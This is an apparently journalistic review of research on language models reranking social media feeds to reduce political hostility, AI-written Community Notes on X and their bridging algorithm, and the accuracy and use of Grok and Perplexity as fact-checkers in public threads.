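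Whenever a participant opened the "For You" feed, the extension intercepted the posts X had sent and passed them to the researchers' server, where a language model scored them. The participant saw the new order about three seconds later, and the control groups had the same delay. The researchers did not need X's cooperation because they rearranged the posts after X had delivered them. But they could not change feeds in the phone app, and they had no access to X's full stock of posts, so any hostile posts they added to a feed had to come from other participants' feeds.

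The model first identified political posts, then counted how many of eight attitudes each one expressed:

- animosity towards the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- a wish to keep away from the other side
- biased judgement of politicised facts

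A post counted as hostile if it had at least four of these features. About a third of political posts met this threshold, and they made up 10.6% of all posts in the average feed.

Piccardi and colleagues ran two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it added about 11 hostile posts a day that matched the participant's politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

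| Measure, 0 to 100 | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the study | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The changes in warmth are small and imprecisely estimated. For people who saw fewer hostile posts, the confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points. Piccardi and colleagues compare the effect to about three years of growth in American affective polarisation. They detected no difference between Democrats and Republicans. Neither experiment changed how calm or excited people felt, and the effects on anger and sadness were no longer significant in the final survey. The effect on warmth lasted at least a day, but the researchers did not measure it after that.

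Participants probably didn't adjust their answers to please the researchers. When asked whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74% said they had noticed nothing, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made.

A platform could lose business if calmer feeds make people use it less. The 2024 draft reports no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. But in the published version, people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*.

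### Longer tests on more platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same technique on 9,386 Americans on X, Facebook and Reddit for six months around the 2024 election. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives, all using classifiers based on language models. Two used Google's Perspective to raise posts that showed curiosity, compassion or reasoning, and one of these also lowered posts with insults and outrage. A third used GPT-4o to find posts that contradict political stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a conservative position. A fourth replaced political posts with ones that a model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would value. The last added news from 95 outlets across the political spectrum.

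On average, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, far below the 0.2 that researchers usually call small. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by 1.5 points, partly because people felt less warmly towards their own party, which not everyone would call an improvement. Only the ranking that moved insults and outrage down and constructive posts up, and the one that added news, had significant effects individually. Adding news did not measurably increase what people knew about the news.

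Participants spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. So a platform might not lose much business by changing its ranking. But participants reported slightly worse experiences, mainly in the groups shown added news or stereotype-breaking posts.

Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking, because it would also apply on phones and give politicians and journalists a reason to write differently. This is plausible but untested, and writers might instead learn to phrase their contempt in ways the classifier misses.

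Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. William Brady and colleagues gave each of 2,000 people one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. A feed ranked by predicted engagement contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election than a feed that showed the newest posts first, and nearly 80% more after it. The third feed gave a lower rank to toxic posts and to posts from people who post very often. Its users saw less toxic content than those on the engagement feed, and after the election they enjoyed Bluesky more. But even the engagement feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the results may not apply to other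 networks.

### What models pick when nobody defines "good"

Pagan and colleagues tested how language models decide for themselves which social media posts deserve attention. They showed GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash random sets of 100 posts from X, Bluesky or Reddit and asked for the best ten. Five of the six prompts asked for posts that were interesting to a general audience, popular, engaging, informative or likely to start a debate, and the sixth just said "Rank these posts". The models saw only the text, with no author names or like counts. Over 100 rounds for each combination of model, platform and prompt, the models made 540,000 decisions about whether to include a post.

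Models from all three companies favoured more polarised posts. On a polarisation scale from 0 to 1, the posts they picked scored 0.13 higher on average than the posts they chose from. The difference was largest for the prompt about debate (0.23). Even when the prompt gave no criterion for ranking, the difference was 0.21, compared with 0.16 when it asked for engaging posts.

Some of the models' apparent preference for polarising posts may be a preference for news. Pagan and colleagues used the same classifier to score polarisation and to sort posts by topic, and the two measures are very close. On X, 45% of the posts were about news and social concerns, and the average polarisation score was 0.45. On Reddit, the figures were 82% and 0.82. The models also picked more news and fewer posts about daily life than they would have by chance. A model that prefers posts about budget votes to posts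 about breakfast could therefore appear to favour polarising content, even if the budget posts are civil.

The results on toxic language don't have this problem. They depended heavily on the prompt. When asked for engaging posts, Claude and Gemini picked posts that were clearly more toxic than average, and GPT-4o Mini picked slightly more toxic ones. When asked for informative posts, all three models avoided toxic posts.

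On X, the models favoured left-leaning authors, whose share was 9 percentage points higher among the selected posts than in the pool, while the share of right-leaning authors was 4.2 points lower. Right-leaning authors still wrote more of the selected posts, roughly 39% against 27%, because they made up 43.4% of the pool and left-leaning authors 17.9%. Pagan and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they write that it inverts the platform's political composition. The lean nearly disappeared when the prompt asked for popular posts. The models had no information about who wrote the posts, so they must have responded to subject or style. Two smaller language models inferred the authors' politics and left more than a third of authors unclassified.

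A language model that gives balanced answers can still put the angriest posts at the top of a feed. Companies train their models to word answers carefully, so a chatbot asked whether the council was right to close the high street will probably give both sides. When the model ranks posts about the closure, it outputs only a list of numbers, which has no wording to moderate. It has to estimate what makes a post worth showing, and the things people discuss most in its training text are often conflicts.

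The audit used models that are now well out of date, and it left out the personal history that X's ranking depends on. The audit is more relevant to products in which a language model chooses posts based on their text, such as Attie, an app from Bluesky that uses Claude to build a feed from a user's description.

### Is lowering hostility a political choice?

Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts down without deleting any. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they were cautious about removing posts because of concerns about censorship. Lowering a post is less restrictive than removing it, since a determined reader can still scroll to it. But exposure to hostile posts fell by 91%, so for most of them lowering had nearly the same effect as removal. People can usually appeal when a post is removed, but they may never find out that one has been lowered.

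The criterion is also open to dispute. Most people would agree that posts supporting political violence do harm, but refusing to cooperate with the other party is an ordinary political position, and voters disagree about which candidates are undemocratic. Requiring four of the eight attitudes means that no single one is enough, but an angry, accurate post about a politician's abuse of power could easily meet four. The ranking had a similar effect on Democrats and Republicans who read the posts, but testing whether it was fair would require knowing whose posts it moved down.

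However, a platform that keeps its existing feed is also making a political choice. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that X's algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted traditional media. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) describes the experiment, in which nearly 5,000 Americans used either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithm moved to the right on questions such as the war in Ukraine. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, partly because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through it. X's current ranking model is newer than the one tested and may behave differently. Chronological order isn't neutral either, since it gives the most space to whoever posts most often.

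Every ranking favours something. This is a good reply to people who want platforms to do nothing, but it does not justify any particular ranking. The case for a ranking that lowers hostility depends on its benefits, which are so far small. Stray and colleagues found no effect on support for partisan violence, and they acknowledge that scholars disagree about whether affective polarisation leads to such violence. On this evidence, a platform could reasonably offer the ranking as an option, but imposing it on everyone would be harder to defend, especially as most of Piccardi's participants could not tell that anything had changed.

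Letting users choose the ranking criterion would answer much of the objection. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that lets people use language models to rerank their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. Some people would use it to see only what they already agree with, a risk Epstein acknowledges for a similar tool his team built. Many others would never open the settings, so whoever wrote the default criterion would still decide what they see.

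## Fact-checking notes written by AI on X

Community Notes, X's system of short corrections, adds text beneath a misleading post without moving the post down the feed. Moving it down would keep some people from seeing it, but the rest wouldn't learn what is wrong with it. Users write the notes, and other users rate them to decide which ones everybody sees. Language models have also been writing notes since September 2025, and by June 2026 one AI system run by X was producing more than half of the notes on display.

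### From a request to a visible note

Community Notes started in January 2021 as a small American trial called Birdwatch. Any user can ask for a note on a post. Volunteers known as contributors write the notes, usually with a link to a source, and other contributors rate them "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". Only contributors can see a note at this stage. If it reaches helpful status, everyone on X sees it under the post. X says its teams cannot edit notes.

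Fortune (2025) reported on a study in which more than 90% of notes stayed unpublished. Many get too few ratings. Others get plenty, but only one political side rates them helpful, and X designed its scoring rule to hold those back.

### How the bridging algorithm scores a note

A simple vote would let whichever side has more contributors choose the notes. X instead uses a bridging algorithm, which favours notes that people find helpful even though they usually disagree. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original version, which predicts every rating as a sum:

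predicted rating = global average + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The global average reflects how readily contributors in general call notes helpful, and the rater term is higher for generous raters. The product at the end is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The note term is the note's score and covers the approval that the other terms don't explain. A note that scores at least 0.40 gets helpful status, and one that scores −0.08 or less counts as not helpful.

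The software adjusts all the numbers until the predicted ratings are as close as possible to the real ones, so people with similar rating histories get similar viewpoint numbers. Negative numbers mostly belong to left-leaning raters and positive ones to right-leaning raters, although the software has no data on how contributors vote in elections.

Suppose somebody posts that the council closed the high street without asking anyone. One contributor writes a note saying that the council did consult residents and that "the shopkeepers' lobby is lying again". A second contributor writes a note that gives the dates of the public consultation and links to the responses. Eighty supporters of the closure, each with a viewpoint of +1, and 20 opponents, each with a viewpoint of −1, rate both notes. The global average is 0.2, and the raters are equally generous, so their rater terms are zero.

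| | "The lobby is lying again" | Dates and a link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supporters who find it helpful | 80 of 80 | 56 of 80 |
| Opponents who find it helpful | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Overall approval | 80% | 70% |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note's score | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Helpful status | No | Yes |

For the note about the lobby, the model predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for supporters and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for opponents, which matches the ratings. The note with the dates has the same approval in both camps, so the viewpoint term is zero and the score is the full difference between 0.2 and 0.7, which is 0.5. This note passes with 70% approval, even though the lobby note fails with 80%.

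The software also applies a penalty that pulls all these numbers towards zero. In the 2022 version, the penalty was five times as large for the note term as for viewpoints, so the model attributed approval to shared viewpoints wherever possible. Wojcik and colleagues preferred missing some good notes to displaying bad ones.

The penalty matters most for notes with few ratings, because it works like a fixed number of extra ratings that all point to a score of zero. Suppose it equals six extra ratings, and equal numbers of people from both camps rate the note with the dates. With 20 ratings, the note scores 0.5 × 20 / 26 = 0.38 and stays hidden. With 200 ratings and the same 70% approval, it scores 0.5 × 200 / 206 = 0.49 and appears. A good note posted after most interested raters have moved on may therefore never reach the threshold.

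X has since added further checks, including a filter that blocks notes whose early ratings split sharply by viewpoint, but some weaknesses remain. According to Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, the model gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology, so someone who checks the source counts no more than someone who glances at the note. Goyal and colleagues propose giving better raters more weight.

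### How an AI writer earns its place

X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes on 2 September 2025. Anyone who isn't already a contributor can build one, using an X account with a verified email address and phone number. The rules appear in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind both X and Grok.

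A new AI writer first submits practice notes that contributors don't rate. It can publish once its latest 50 notes pass three automatic tests. The first requires at least 95% of the notes to have links that open, and the second requires a classifier to find at least 98% free of harassment and abuse. The third uses a small language model trained on past ratings to predict whether people will find each note helpful, based on whether it addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the lowest-scoring fifth of past helpful notes, and no more than 30% may fall below the lowest-scoring twentieth. None of the tests checks whether a note is true or whether the linked page supports it. X leaves those checks to the raters, who see a label saying that AI wrote the note.

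After that, a quota limits how many notes the writer can submit. It depends mainly on the hit rate, which is the share of recent notes that reached helpful status minus the share that raters rejected. If 18 of a writer's last 100 notes reached helpful status and raters rejected 3, the hit rate is 15% and the writer can submit up to 200 notes a day. At 10% the limit is 50, and at 20% it is 500, the maximum. A writer whose last ten verdicts include eight rejections can submit only two a day.

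This formula does not apply to human writers. Among their notes with enough ratings to judge, 10.4% reach helpful status and raters reject 9.0%. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a hit rate of 1.4%. The AI rules would allow a writer with that record about five notes a day.

AI writers must choose posts from lists that X supplies. These lists contain posts for which users have requested a note, and the longest also includes posts under which people have tagged Grok to ask whether the post is true. The shortest list has about 430 new posts a day and the longest about 24,000. Writers get the longer lists only if their earlier notes did well. Of 65 accounts that started the process, 32 published notes, and 19 of those are still active.

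### X's own writer takes over

The number of AI-written notes rose from 93 in September 2025 to 8,109 in February 2026, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by R Street, an American think tank. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May. It worried that power over fact-checking was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". But in October, DiResta's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) reported that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system.

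X calls its system the Community Writer. Two versions of Grok research each post and draft notes, and X has trained one of them on what raters found helpful in the past. Other models then discard the drafts they predict raters won't like. Once a note is out, the software checks its ratings every minute and withdraws the note if it seems unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings.

In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status, while using 22% of contributors' ratings. Per rating, it produced almost four times as many helpful notes as all other writers, human and AI, combined. Much of this difference comes from choosing posts that are likely to get a note and withdrawing failing notes early, so it doesn't mean that each note is four times as good.

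Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI notes, 30% had only human notes, and 28% had both. Miller and colleagues take the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. They conclude that AI adds to human work without replacing it. R Street's data support this up to March, since human output held steady at roughly 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month. But some of the posts with only AI notes would surely have received a human one if the AI had not written one first. X could find out how many by withholding its AI writer from a random sample of posts.

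The same company now runs the platform, writes the scoring code, trains the model and produces most of the visible notes. It has some safeguards against abuse. X publishes the scoring code and the ratings, and it has released the Community Writer's software. Its writer gets the same quotas as outsiders, and human raters can reject any note. However, the raters and the bridging algorithm can only assess the notes they are given. If a latent bias makes Grok less likely to question certain claims, other writers would have to notice the gap.

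Note writing was already concentrated in 2024, when the top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of all helpful notes, according to Indicator. But that 1% was hundreds of people with different interests and blind spots, out of the 30,000 to 40,000 who wrote at least one note each month.

### A field test with outside researchers

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) is the most careful comparison of AI and human notes. Li and Bakker built an AI note writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched for evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether a note was needed and wrote it. GPT-5-mini rejected 29.0% of the posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and another 6.9% for lack of evidence. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings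 from 42,521 people.

On a scale from 0 to 1, centrist raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones. The advantage was similar among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. Li and Bakker describe the AI notes as more popular across the political spectrum, which is true of the three group averages. But their fitted curve for this advantage drops below zero among strongly right-leaning raters, who seem to have preferred notes by people.

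Even so, only 13.07% of the AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. Timing is the likely reason. People can write a note as soon as they see a post, while the AI could write one only after enough users had flagged the post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came first. The median human note received 51 ratings and the median AI note received 22, so the penalty for having few ratings affected the AI notes more.

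To remove this difference, Li and Bakker kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, so that each note had the same number of ratings from the same people. If 300 people rate an early human note and 40 rate a later AI note, but 25 rate both, only the ratings from those 25 count. They then ran X's scoring algorithm again on the remaining 13,721 ratings, which covered 1,674 notes on 663 posts. The AI notes had an average score of 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. With so few ratings per note, hardly any notes passed the threshold. The rates were 2.40% for AI notes and 1.89% for human notes, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

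The common-rater comparison, which uses people who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, can't correct for the order in which they read the notes. Someone who learns the facts from the first note may find the second redundant, or may judge it more knowledgeably. The AI notes' advantage is also modest. The two notes got equal ratings 71.0% of the time, while the AI note was rated higher in 15.8% of cases and the human note in 13.2%.

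R Street reports a much larger gap in the AI's favour, with 18.0% of AI notes reaching helpful status compared with 8.9% of human notes. But its figures cover every human note on X, including many on cryptocurrency spam and other posts that AI writers mostly ignore. Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, so their study is the better test of quality.

Raters' stated reasons suggest why they liked the AI notes. They credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes (58.2% against 51.2%) and called them argumentative or biased less often (15.4% against 22.3%). The AI cited Reuters far more than human writers did, while human writers cited X itself most often. The AI's main weakness was correcting posts that didn't need it. In less favourable ratings, raters called AI notes unnecessary 36.6% of the time, compared with 25.7% for human notes, often because the model had taken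 a joke or an opinion literally.

### Notes that Grok drafts and people revise

In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note when an experienced contributor flags a post. Contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes, and Grok then decides whether to write a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined all 19,146 versions written up to 5 May, on 10,600 posts.

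The suggestions helped, as final versions scored significantly higher than first drafts. Grok adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a source but only 1.2% of those that expressed a moral or personal judgement, which seems sensible for a fact-checking note. Almost half of all suggestions contained nothing verifiable.

Yet only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of AI notes and 9.0% of human notes in the same period. A shortage of raters explains the gap better than the way notes were counted. The median collaborative note had 5 raters across all its versions, while the median human note had 23. Each revision also starts with no ratings, and only 40.9% of people who rated a first version came back for the second. Counting each version as a separate note could explain some of the gap, but there were fewer than two versions per post, so counting posts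 instead would raise the collaborative share to little more than 3%.

Collaborative Notes may still be worth having, because 76.5% of the posts they covered had no other note. De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings over from one version of a note to the next. This would reduce the penalty for having few ratings, though X would need to work out how well an old rating applies to a revised note.

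### What a visible note does to a post

Several studies find that people share a post less once it has a note. In the cleanest test, Wojcik and colleagues, who then worked at Twitter, showed notes to a randomly chosen group of users during normal browsing and hid them from another group. People who saw the notes were 25 to 34% less likely to like or repost the posts.

Later studies measured the spread of whole posts. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) built a comparison for each post from others that had been spreading in the same way before the note appeared. Miller and colleagues report the study's main result as a 46% drop in reposts. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) put the average reduction at 62.0%, using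 237,677 posts and their chains of reposts. The odds that an author would delete the post also roughly doubled.

These effects are probably larger than in Twitter's experiment because preventing one repost also prevents the later reposts it would have led to. The post-level studies count those later reposts, but they depend on finding comparable posts, while random assignment removes that need.

A note can only reduce the sharing that comes after it, so if half of a post's reposts happen before the note appears, a 46% drop afterwards reduces the total by only 23%. Chuai and colleagues warn that notes may come too late for the early stage, when posts spread fastest. AI can shorten part of the delay. When the Community Writer and somebody else both wrote a note on a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. But people still have to rate the notes, and R Street found that this took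 about six hours for the median note that got a verdict, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Musk said in July 2026 that X would send users direct messages about posts that receive a note, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*. These messages could reach people who saw a post before the note appeared. Notes seem to do less to change the habits of people who post misleading material (*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, 2026).

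All these effects come from notes in general, most of which people wrote. AI notes look much the same to ordinary readers because X puts the AI label on the rating form and the note's detail page. They therefore probably reduce sharing by a similar amount.

### Popular, true and persuasive

Notes can be judged by whether raters approve of them, whether they are accurate, and whether they change readers' beliefs. Raters can approve of a false note, and readers can see an accurate one without changing their beliefs. Approval is by far the best measured of the three, because users record it with every rating on X.

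There is much less evidence on whether the notes are accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but it appeared before X let AI write notes and covered a subject on which experts largely agree. In Li and Bakker's data, raters who had complaints about a note called it incorrect about equally often whether it was written by AI (24.0%) or a human (22.6%). So raters preferred the AI's sources and tone but did not find its notes more accurate. Neither Li and Bakker nor Miller and colleagues had experts check how many of the AI notes were true.

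Some AI-written notes were plainly false. In October 2025, an AI writer with the pseudonym Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note saying that a new MSNBC video of a "No Kings" protest in Boston dated from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it that he later deleted. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes this case and others, including a note apparently written as though Trump had not returned to the presidency, which raters also did not approve. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) ranked Zesty Walnut Grackle first that autumn, with 174 of its 1,143 notes rated helpful.

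The main evidence on whether notes change beliefs is a survey experiment by Wojcik and colleagues from April 2022. Twitter users read misleading posts with or without notes that the algorithm had scored highly. Those who saw the notes were about 26% less likely to agree with the post's main claim, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. But the notes did not significantly change ratings of how accurate the post was. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some readers accept that a claim is wrong but still feel that the post expresses a larger truth. People wrote all the notes, so the experiment does not show whether AI notes work equally well. It also does not show how long the effect lasts, because participants read the notes and answered the questions in the same survey.

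X's incentives for AI writers all reward approval. Ratings determine the quota, train the models that write and select notes, and trigger withdrawals. Approval often goes with accuracy, since false claims and weak sources annoy people on both sides. But suppose most residents in the high street consultation opposed the closure. A note reporting their opposition would be true and relevant, but supporters of the closure may reject it. A note saying only that the council held a consultation would also be true and offend nobody, but it would leave out what readers most need to know. A model trained on ratings would learn to write the second note. If it wrote the first, the software might withdraw it after a few bad ratings.

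The risk is greatest where one side rejects the evidence altogether. According to DiResta, it is an article of faith in Trump's movement that American elections are rigged and that journalists and fact-checkers lie about it. A correct note on such a claim may never win approval from both sides, however well written. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* draws on interviews with 29 professional fact-checkers. Many of them wanted AI to help with drafts and volunteers to handle simple claims, while experts investigated the contentious ones.

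R Street offers some evidence against the idea that AI writers succeed by avoiding controversy. Among notes on politics, 15.8% of those written by AI reached helpful status, compared with 5.7% of those written by humans. But R Street sorted notes by keywords, so a note correcting the date of a politician's speech counts as political even if nobody disputes the date. A better test would have fact-checkers judge a sample of AI notes on display and a sample of notes that the Community Writer withdrew, without knowing the ratings. If many of the withdrawn notes were true and important, X would be discarding good corrections because they were unpopular.

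## Asking a chatbot to settle a dispute in a public thread

Community Notes usually appear hours after a post, and only if people who normally disagree approve of them. Anyone on X can get a verdict much faster by replying to a post with "@grok is this true?". Grok's answer appears in the thread without anybody checking it first. Perplexity runs a similar account on X.

### What happens after the tag

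Suppose a resident posts that the council closed the high street without consulting anyone, and a neighbour replies, tagging Grok to ask if this is true. The model receives the post and the question, can search X and the web, and replies below the question. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that the median wait for a reply in early 2026 was 59 seconds.

*Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) found that Grok replied to only about 62% of the posts that tagged it between August and November 2025. X limited how often people could use Grok, with tighter limits for those without a paid subscription.

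People often question a chatbot in a public thread for the benefit of other readers, who would not see the answer in a private chat. Mei and colleagues had a language model label 41,735 English exchanges with Grok. The user wanted support for an argument in 18.9% of them and was arguing with Grok in 13.5%. One person repeatedly asked Grok for the names of anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of COVID-19, ten at a time, and used the lists in a dispute.

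Either side in a dispute can ask a chatbot, and a differently worded question may get a different answer. The Quint, an Indian news site, describes an argument in which Grok and Perplexity endorsed a post comparing two Indian states. Another user then reworded the question, and Perplexity's answer changed. Someone who reads only one of these answers can't tell how much it depended on the wording.

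Users sometimes ask chatbots questions that have no factual answer. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 182,707 threads involving Grok for *@GrokSet*, and the most common subjects included Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine and vaccine safety. One user asked which of three Nigerian politicians a voter should choose on competence and credibility, and Grok gave Peter Obi "a narrow edge".

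Tagging Grok may protect people from abuse. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 100 replies that disputed false claims on subjects such as vaccines and election fraud. Of the 50 replies that people wrote in their own words, 36 drew a personal attack within 24 hours, compared with none of the 50 that used Grok.

But the two groups were doing slightly different things. The Grok group included people who had only asked whether a claim was true, which is less provocative than calling it false. A correction also needed at least one reply to enter the sample, and that reply could have been Grok's own answer, so some people who tagged Grok may have had no human readers. The study also counted only attacks on the person making the correction, which left out any insults aimed at Grok, and Mei and colleagues saw many of those.

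### How many people ask, and how many see the answer

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025, Grok's first three months in X's threads. Users made general requests for information in 36.6% of the prompts and asked Grok to verify something in 17.8%. The rest included debates, jokes and requests for images.

In these data, 76.8% of users tagged Grok only once. This probably overstates how many people tried it once and lost interest, because Bobek and colleagues drew a random sample of Grok's replies, and someone who tagged it ten times could easily appear in it only once.

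Most of Grok's replies reach few people. The median reply in this sample got 44 views and no likes. In the later data from Mei and colleagues, the median reply had 20 views after two days, while the median post at the top of a thread had 39,304. People typically tag Grok hours after the original post, when most readers have moved on. Migliarini and colleagues found that Grok's replies get 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than human replies in the same thread. The smaller number of replies could mean that Grok settled the argument or that people weren't interested in its answer.

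Most of Grok's replies get few views, but it posts so many that the total is large. Mei and colleagues found an average of 147 views per reply, far above the median because a few replies spread widely. Grok was posting about 13,000 replies an hour, so if that average holds in all languages, its replies were getting roughly 46 million views a day.

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) has the largest count of fact-checking requests. The latest of its several versions, from September 2026, counts 1,555,275 requests in English to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. An earlier version counted 1,671,841 requests, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, less than half the 17.8% that Bobek and colleagues found.

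Language does not seem to explain the gap. It could have done so if Renault and colleagues had divided English requests by interactions in every language, since only about half of the posts that tag Grok are in English. But if 1,671,841 requests were 7.6% of interactions, the total was only about 22 million over the whole period. That seems too low to include all languages, because Mei and colleagues counted 7.1 million posts tagging Grok in a single busy week of August 2025.

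The gap more likely comes from what each study counted. Bobek and colleagues had a language model read each exchange and label its purpose, so an indirect question such as "source?" could count as verification. Renault and colleagues counted requests to fact-check a post, which seems narrower. Mei and colleagues also had a model label each exchange and got 21.7%, although they allowed several labels per exchange. Roughly a fifth is probably the better estimate of how often people want something verified, and 7.6% is probably the better estimate of how often they ask outright for a fact-check.

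### How often Grok agrees with professionals

Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate posts that users had asked the bots about. In the latest version, which covers 188 posts, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. In an earlier version, which covered only 100 posts, Grok agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time, significantly less than the 64.0% agreement among the fact-checkers. Bobek and colleagues still cite the older figure.

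Based on the newer numbers, Grok disagrees with a professional fact-checker about as often as another professional would, but that doesn't make it equally good. Two fact-checkers may disagree about whether an accurate statistic without context is "misleading" or "mostly true", while a bot may have the statistic wrong, and both count as one disagreement. Scoring Grok only on posts where all three professionals agreed would separate its errors from differences in judgment.

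Grok and Perplexity often disagree. In the earlier version, they gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had checked. For 13.6%, one bot rated the post true and the other false, and in the remaining third they differed less sharply. Wack and Warren found much higher agreement when they had a Perplexity model check a sample of Grok's verdicts from early 2026. Where it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Agreement was probably higher mainly because these figures leave out Grok's mixed verdicts, which are the hardest to match.

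Readers would find many of Grok's answers hard to check. Only 30.4% of those that Wack and Warren examined named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. X is stricter with AI writers on Community Notes, who must include a working link in almost all of their practice notes.

The best-documented failures happen during wars, when people ask chatbots about events before reliable reports exist. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from the first days of that conflict and found that Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory answers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reports that the X accounts of both Grok and Perplexity confirmed a false story about Chinese cargo planes taking military aid to Iran. A reader who checked one bot's answer with the other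 would have become more confident in the false story.

The problem returned after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* describes feeds full of fake war footage, posted partly because X pays users for views. But Grok's accuracy during wars is a poor guide to its average accuracy, because only 5% of the answered requests in Wack and Warren's data were about whether an image or video was real, while almost 90% were about whether a stated fact was true.

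Indicator advises against relying on Grok to check a single fast-moving story or an image from a conflict, though it thinks Grok's verdicts may be right more often than wrong overall. It also publicly tracks the posts that attract the most requests, reasoning that when many people ask "is this true?" about a post, it is probably either viral misinformation or real news.

### Republicans ask Grok, Democrats ask Perplexity

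People who ask Grok for a fact-check are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse is true of Perplexity users. Supporters of both parties ask about posts by Republicans more often than by Democrats. That may partly reflect what they see, since Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm promoted conservative content.

Both bots are also more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Renault and colleagues note that earlier research with professional fact-checkers and ordinary raters found the same pattern. So Grok's ratings don't favor its Republican users, at least on average. According to Mei and colleagues, some users accuse Grok of serving the left and the mainstream media, often because it has rejected a conspiracy theory.

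### What the answers do to beliefs

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true, some with fact-checks by ChatGPT. The model identified most of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. They lowered belief in true headlines that ChatGPT wrongly called false, and raised belief in false headlines it was unsure about. ChatGPT labelled only 15% of the true headlines as true, so its users had little chance of becoming more accurate.

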